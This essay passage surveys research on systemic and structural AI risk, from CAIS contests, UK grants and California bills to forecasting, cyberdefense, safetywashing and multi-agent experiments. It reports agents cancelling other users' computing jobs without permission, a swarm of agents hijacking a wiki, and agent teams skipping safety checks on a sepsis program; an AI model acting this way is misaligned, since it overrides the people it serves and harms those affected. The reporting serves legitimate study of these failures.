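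SafeBench, a later contest, offered $250,000 in prizes for new benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy co-founded by Hendrycks's co-author Eric Schmidt, funded it. *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* invited entries until 25 February 2025 in robustness, monitoring and alignment, as before, and in a fourth category called "Safety Applications".

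CAIS's best-funded research contest no longer used the term "systemic safety". The new name is more accurate in one way, because the old category had always been limited to uses of ML. But the change also removed "systemic", the only word in the four headings that might have prompted an engineer to ask what surrounds the model.

A contest for benchmarks narrows the subject further, because a benchmark needs a task researchers can repeat and scores they can compare. Forecasting and repairing security holes both fit this well. A researcher could also test whether AI agents cooperate in a simulated race. But no benchmark can measure whether the managers of two real companies trust each other, or whether a tired reviewer will investigate another alarm after a day of false ones.

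According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, SafeBench attracted nearly 100 entries and rewarded eight of them. One winner, Cybench, tests AI agents on problems from hacking competitions. Such a test helps a company decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Whether the company acts on a bad result depends on how it is run and perhaps on what its rivals are doing.

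### The British grants and a different meaning

In May 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", which its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) would manage. A first round opened that October with £4 million, enough for about 20 projects at up to £200,000 each. This was much more than CAIS had offered in its contests, and researchers received the money before doing the work rather than as a prize afterward.

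The institute used the term for protecting the social systems and infrastructure where people deploy AI. One of the government's examples was the spread of fake images, which a project could try to slow by changing the online platforms that carry them instead of the models that produce them. The government also mentioned cyberattacks and unexpected AI failures in finance or health care.

On the 2021 list, by contrast, systemic safety meant using ML as the tool. Suppose a team of sociologists finds that showing people a warning before they share a video halves the spread of fake ones. The project could qualify for a British grant, but it wouldn't be systemic safety in the 2021 sense because it didn't use ML. An ML program that repairs security holes in a power company's software would fit both definitions.

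The British meaning is closer to structural risk because it includes direct work on institutions, but it still mostly concerns how society copes with AI that companies have already built. For example, a bank can protect itself against a faulty trading program without changing the pressure that led its developer to release it early.

It is hard to know whether the institute took the phrase from Hendrycks and colleagues. It could have come through CAIS, which says it was one of the main technical advisers to the British task force in 2023 on the scientific program of its AI Safety Summit. The government turned that task force into the institute later that year. But "systemic" is a common word among engineers and financial regulators, and the difference in meaning suggests that British officials could easily have arrived at it themselves.

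A 2024 Stanford course used "systemic" in yet another way. It distinguished "systemic" safety issues from "model-specific" ones, so the word described a kind of problem, regardless of what tool might solve it. The course relied mainly on computer science publications but also discussed the social side of using AI.

The phrase "systemic safety" therefore isn't a reliable way to trace the 2021 list's influence. A researcher who uses it may mean intrusion detectors, safer hospitals or almost anything else outside the model. This looseness probably helped the term spread, because people with different projects could all use it. It also made the term less useful for deciding what to fund, which a list of research problems is supposed to help with.

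### Safety duties in a California bill

CAIS's sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, can lobby for particular laws. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill introduced by state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to developers of models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, and it also covered some expensive modifications of such models.

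Several of the bill's provisions resemble what the 2023 overview recommended that companies do about organizational risk. A developer would have had to write a safety and security plan before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster such as mass deaths. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

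SB 1047 also protected employees who told the authorities about serious dangers. Under the bill, the risk officer in the overview's short story could have taken the warnings to California's attorney general, and the company would not have been allowed to retaliate. The executives could still have ignored the warnings, but they would have had to expect them to reach someone who could sue.

Audits and plans don't create a safety culture. A company could write an impressive plan and give it to employees who have no time to follow it. The reporting duty might have helped more, because it would have forced managers to find out about small failures quickly.

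The bill would also have reduced one kind of competition, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all have had to pay for an audit, and none would have fallen behind the others by doing so. This would have worked only among companies the law could reach, and California has no power over a laboratory in China that does no business in the state. Neither this bill nor any other state law could have ended a race between countries.

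Opponents used that limit as an argument against the bill. OpenAI said the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules because AI affected national security and American competitiveness. Hendrycks and colleagues had predicted in 2021 that officials would hesitate to regulate AI for fear of foreign competitors. Concern about an international race worked against a law on companies' internal practices, so the two categories from the 2023 overview were hard to separate in practice.

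The legislature weakened the bill in August 2024, partly in response to Anthropic, by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to punish companies before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a company was using its model in a risky setting.

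Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require outside audits, so the public has to rely more on the companies' own accounts.

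## Has technical research addressed risks outside the model?

Large AI companies employ many of the people who work on technical safety, so their research plans are good evidence of what the field considers its job. In April 2025, thirty Google DeepMind researchers published one of the most detailed of these plans, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They were preparing for AI as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, which they thought plausible by 2030. They listed structural risks as one of four risk areas but set them aside.

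### Google DeepMind's reasons for leaving structure out

The plan sorts severe harms by what drives them. Besides misuse, it covers misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does something its developer didn't intend, and mistakes, in which the AI does harm without realizing it. For example, an AI running a power grid might burn out a line that needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and the plan lists the main drivers of these risks as "incentives, culture, etc." This category covers much of the 2023 overview's chapters on AI races and organizations.

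The researchers concentrated on misuse and misalignment, which both involve an adversary. They expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to make severe mistakes rare. They considered structural risks harder to address, calling them "a much bigger category" in which each risk often needs its own approach. They said many of these risks also need new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily create.

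The Google DeepMind researchers clearly knew the subject. Allan Dafoe, a co-author, also co-wrote the 2019 article on structural risk, and the lead author, Rohin Shah, had questioned the word "structural" in a forum discussion. Their reason for setting it aside is convincing for a race between two countries. It is less convincing for culture, since Google DeepMind can decide on its own who may stop a release. The company may well work on this elsewhere, but its technical researchers didn't treat it as their problem.

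The DeepMind researchers expected some of their work to help indirectly. If developers can train a model to meet any target they choose, a regulator can require targets that are hard to write as exact rules. The researchers also proposed using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, so that attackers with a dangerous model could do less damage. The 2021 list had proposed almost the same thing under systemic safety. In the DeepMind plan it is a defense against misuse, so someone could do systemic safety research under that plan without using the term.

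### Counts of published research

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a keyword search, then a check with a language model, to narrow the collection to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A language model then sorted these into eight subjects based on their titles and abstracts.

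The companies' research focused on alignment and on testing models before release. They consistently gave low priority to policy, governance and the effects of released products, and safety research on AI agents was "notably absent". Strauss and colleagues also ran a separate keyword search for areas they considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with these areas.

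These figures are only indirect evidence about structural risk. A paper on a chatbot's errors in hospitals counts as research on deployment even if it doesn't cover why the hospital bought the chatbot or why the company released it. Competition between developers was not one of the eight subjects, so a paper about it would probably have been counted under policy and governance. The sample also leaves out papers from nonprofits such as CAIS unless a co-author worked at one of the eleven institutions.

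In an earlier, narrower survey in 2024, Oscar Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 technical safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They named multi-agent safety, which deals with how AI systems affect one another, as one of three areas where the companies had published little or nothing and had little incentive to do more.

Strauss and colleagues blamed commercial incentives. They also blamed concern about existential risk, which they thought leads researchers to see the model itself as the source of danger. They didn't test either explanation. The CAIS lists are a counterexample to the second, because Hendrycks and his co-authors cared about existential risk and still wrote at length about companies and governments. But it could be right about researchers inside companies, who may have shared the concern without taking up that part of the lists.

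Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers a wider range of organizations and has about 800 links, sorted by research agenda. Six agendas are grouped under "Multi-agent first", including theories of how several AI systems behave together and attempts to align institutions or markets as well as models. These six have 62 outputs in total, about 8% of those in the review, compared with about 200 for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

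The staffing estimates are even more lopsided. The review's website estimates that about ten full-time-equivalent researchers work on *Theory for aligning multiple AIs* and five to ten on *Aligning what?*, the agenda that covers institutions, economies and cultures. It estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies adjust models' behavior through further training, though it qualifies this with "in some sense", since much of that work also improves products.

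The counts are approximate, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and a commenter found that the titles of all three outputs listed for their own organization were invented. More importantly, the reviewers deliberately excluded policy, "resilience and indirect risk", and automated cybersecurity, so their figures can't show whether researchers neglected cyberdefense. These exclusions are evidence that professional reviewers of technical AI safety can leave out much of systemic safety and still expect readers to accept their overview of the field.

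*Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international statement of research priorities, gives societal resilience its own chapter of about six pages, with sections on monitoring the AI ecosystem, responding to incidents, and building institutions for AI agents. The first edition, a year earlier, treated these subjects as part of controlling AI systems. The change suggests that structural subjects are gaining status among people who write research agendas, though a chapter in an agenda doesn't mean that anyone has done the research.

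### Forecasting improved, but did decisions?

The 2021 list named two problems for systemic safety, forecasting and cyberdefense, and researchers have since made a lot of progress on both. On Autocast, a forecasting test that Hendrycks's group published in 2022, the best model initially scored only 65%, while human forecasters together scored about 92%.

In September 2024, CAIS released a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine, which searched the web and reasoned with OpenAI's GPT-4o. CAIS called it superhuman. On 177 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the bot was right 87.7% of the time and the human crowd 87.0%, a difference of roughly one question.

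Critics suspected that the bot had access to some of the answers. Such tests use questions about events that have already happened, and a search engine can easily return an article written afterward, even if the researchers try to filter by date. Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier AI forecasting system, ran the bot's code on several hundred newer questions and found that it did clearly worse than the crowd. The criticism doesn't show that AI forecasts are useless, but the bot's lead was only one question, so even a small leak of answers could account for it.

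The safest test is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs such a test, and in October 2025 it reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, still forecast better than the best model. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

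These contests usually measure forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 on that question if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The score measures the accuracy of forecasts, not their effect on decisions, but the 2021 list called for forecasts so that leaders would make fewer rash decisions in a crisis. To test whether forecasts have that effect, researchers would have to give them to some decision-makers and not to others, perhaps in war games, and compare what the two groups did.

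Better information could make a race worse, according to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. So far, forecasting research has produced a useful tool but no good evidence that the tool reduces any structural risk.

### Cyberdefense and the same tool in other hands

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the flaws the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software. The winners received $4 million, and the finalists agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use.

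This is almost exactly the work recommended in the 2021 list, and it is probably the clearest technical success in systemic safety. The software that hospitals and water companies depend on is safer if somebody repairs it cheaply and quickly. But finding flaws and fixing them are different skills, and the systems didn't repair 11 of the flaws they found. An attacker can download the same programs and only needs to find flaws.

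AI agents have themselves become a source of attacks. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions two recent cases of serious harm. One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the other, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. The agents' shared goal was to solve a security task. Skills that developers want for defense can thus cause damage even without a human attacker.

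Cyberdefense would reduce structural risk if it changed the balance between attack and defense enough for governments to fear each other less. A contest with planted flaws can't show whether it would, because the contest had no opponent who adapts. The effect depends on how fast organizations install patches, and on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders in the weeks before they do. A hospital that takes six months to update its computers gains little from a patch that AI wrote in an hour. Hiring staff to install the patch, or making the software company liable for the delay, is outside ML.

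### An organizational worry becomes a correlation

One critic of the x-risk sheets had feared that they would encourage safetywashing, which means passing off ordinary AI progress as safety. Companies that want good publicity and researchers who want grants both have reasons to do this. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure the problem. Most of them, including Hendrycks, worked at CAIS, and they built on the 2022 guide's advice that safety research should improve safety more than it improves general capability.

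Their question was whether a model scores better on a safety benchmark simply because it is a better model. They answered it in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted mix of tests along which the models differ most. The mix accounted for about 71% of the variation.
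3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the third and fourth change places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the most capable model is the least safe.

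Ren and colleagues adjusted every score so that higher meant safer and reported the correlations as percentages. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts, a task used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
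| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
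| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A company could raise its scores on those by training a larger model and then announce that it had made AI safer. Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to work on problems that greater capability doesn't solve and leave the others to the rest of the field.

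That advice raises a problem for forecasting research. In the same study, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across language models, because a model that answers more questions correctly gets a better score even if its confidence is poorly calibrated. The questions came from a knowledge test and weren't about future events, but forecasting is probably similar. If so, forecasting, one of the two problems CAIS had recommended for systemic safety, would fail CAIS's own test, and ordinary AI progress would solve much of it anyway.

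Some of the objections came from readers of the summary post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). One pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. Another reader noted that a benchmark on which all models score about the same is useless for advertising, even if the small differences in score closely track capability. Co-author adamk largely agreed with both readers and called correlations "a good first step" toward finding which safety problems would persist.

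Later work strengthened the first objection. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One benchmark asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The share of safe records that models correctly accepted correlated at 0.85 with scores on a general knowledge test among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among twenty. Scoring the same answers by accuracy on both safe and unsafe records gave a correlation of 0.71. The result therefore depends on which models researchers include and how they score the answers.

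Wang and colleagues also found that a program that calls every record unsafe would score 0.69 on this benchmark, higher than five of the 21 real models. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. A program that calls everything unsafe gets 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe, here 0.527. A company that used this score to choose the safest model could therefore pick one that flags everything.

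The organizational part of *Safetywashing* remains mostly untested. Ren and colleagues suggested that safetywashing happens because readers assume that anything from a safety team is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers tailor their grant applications to what funders like. Their method can identify misleading benchmarks, but it can't detect premature releases. They gave the example of Google DeepMind reporting a bias test that mostly measures capability, but they didn't systematically study press releases or grant applications.

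### Diffusion of responsibility in a team of AI agents

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 applied ideas about organizations to AI. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked why a group of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent using the same model. They suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave problems to each other.

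In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95% of the cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The budget allowed for treating only 14, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

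Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models on writing a program that detects sepsis cases. In some runs, one agent did the job alone. In others, a manager divided it among eight programmers, all copies of the same model. Each combination of model and arrangement had about 30 runs. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

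In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different task.

The transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it if they did notice. On average across the models, a single agent caught 24 points more cases than a team. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviors, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

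Peer review usually failed as a remedy, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system usually failed too. The best remedy was for the manager to write down what safety required before dividing up the work, and to name one agent as safety lead with the power to change any file.

Human companies could learn something from this, since "safety is everyone's job" is a common slogan. The fictional risk officer in the 2023 overview had responsibility but no power to stop anyone, while the agents' safety lead had both. But fear for one's career and the memory of recent successful launches mattered a great deal at NASA, and AI agents have neither. The programmers in the basic arrangement also had no direct contact with one another, so some of their neglect was obedience to narrow instructions.

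The explanation also has weaknesses. The language model that labeled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which might have biased it toward finding neglect in the bad runs, although it had to support each label with a quotation. Testing and fixing weren't randomly assigned, so something else could have caused both the neglect and the poor results. In the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models came from Anthropic.

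### Separate agents for separate people

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource, which is closer to a collective action problem. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models from three developers, usually 20 times per scenario. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The other settings involve appointments at a full clinic, a queue of software changes before a deadline, and group orders or bookings.

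In each setting, the experiments compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team of agents, one per person, that could message each other. The table gives results for the two Claude models. The computing and software scores are percentages of the best possible result. The clinic score is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

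| Setting | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders, one person made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams did.

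Selfishness doesn't explain most of these failures. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading a message that contained the request. Many of these agents failed their own users too, so this wasn't a prisoner's dilemma.

Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had better total results than runs of the same scenario without it, because it freed computing time for other work. Scoring agents only on group performance would have rewarded them for overriding the people they were supposed to share with.

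Different remedies helped with different tasks. A lead agent helped with the computing budget but made little difference for group orders. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, higher than the coordinator's rate. For group orders, blocking payment until an agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while rerunning them unchanged fixed 46%.

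All of these remedies need somebody who can set the rules for everyone, as a clinic can for its booking system. Nobody can do that for the United States and China. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledged that a lead isn't always available in systems that arise on their own. They also hadn't checked the language models' judgements about permission against human ones, and language models had helped to write every scenario.

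These experiments do study structure, because changing one agent's character wouldn't fix most of the failures. But they don't examine the agents' developers. Both projects came through Anthropic's fellowship program and had Anthropic researchers as coauthors. A company has good commercial reasons to find out why its agents work badly together, and weaker ones to pay for a study of whether competition makes it release them too soon.

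### Did the CAIS lists cause any of this?

Srinivasan and colleagues cite the 2021 list, along with the 2016 one, as research on aligning individual AI systems. They apparently didn't use its fourth area. For cooperation between AI systems, they cite Dafoe and co-authors. For diffusion of responsibility, they cite a 1968 psychology experiment on bystanders and Vaughan's book on the Challenger disaster. Paliskara and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, but none of the CAIS lists.

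Some of these rival sources are older than the lists. In May 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, usually called ARCHES. They sorted research by how many people and how many AI systems it involved, and argued that work on one person with one AI system wouldn't be enough. They also warned that a situation with many owners and obedient AI systems could still end in disaster, two years before Hendrycks and a collaborator gave the same warning. The Google DeepMind researchers cite ARCHES in their 2025 plan when explaining that most such failures would count as structural risks.

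Dafoe and several co-authors set out a program for cooperative AI in December 2020, nine months before the 2021 list. Hendrycks and colleagues cited this work, so it influenced the list's treatment of cooperation. Work on automated cyberdefense is even older. In 2016, DARPA held a contest between programs that found and repaired security holes, though deep learning played little part in such work at the time.

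The lists' influence is easiest to see in work from Hendrycks's group and CAIS, which produced Autocast, FiveThirtyNine and *Safetywashing*. Each took up an idea from the 2021 list or the 2022 guide. There is little evidence of influence elsewhere. Even Krueger, in a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, said that technical researchers should do much more to support governance, and that hardly anyone in the safety community understood the researchers who already studied AI's social effects.

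Citation totals can't show whether the lists influenced research. They show that people knew of a paper, but authors often cite a well-known list in the first paragraph only to establish that safety is important. Searching for names can also mislead, since the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others that Wang and colleagues cite is the one that introduced MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. A missing citation doesn't rule out influence either, because someone who first heard about Challenger in a CAIS course would probably cite Vaughan. Better evidence would come from asking researchers how they chose their problems, or from comparing the later work of people who took the courses with that of similar applicants who didn't get in.

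The timing of the two agent studies also has a simpler explanation. In 2021 few people had AI agents that could share a calendar or a budget, so researchers had little to experiment on. Paliskara and colleagues quote a forecast that a single product, Anthropic's Claude Code, would write more than 20% of the public changes on the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of 2026. Once many agents were working in the same places, their failures to cooperate became an engineering problem that companies would have wanted to solve even if nobody had written a list of risks.
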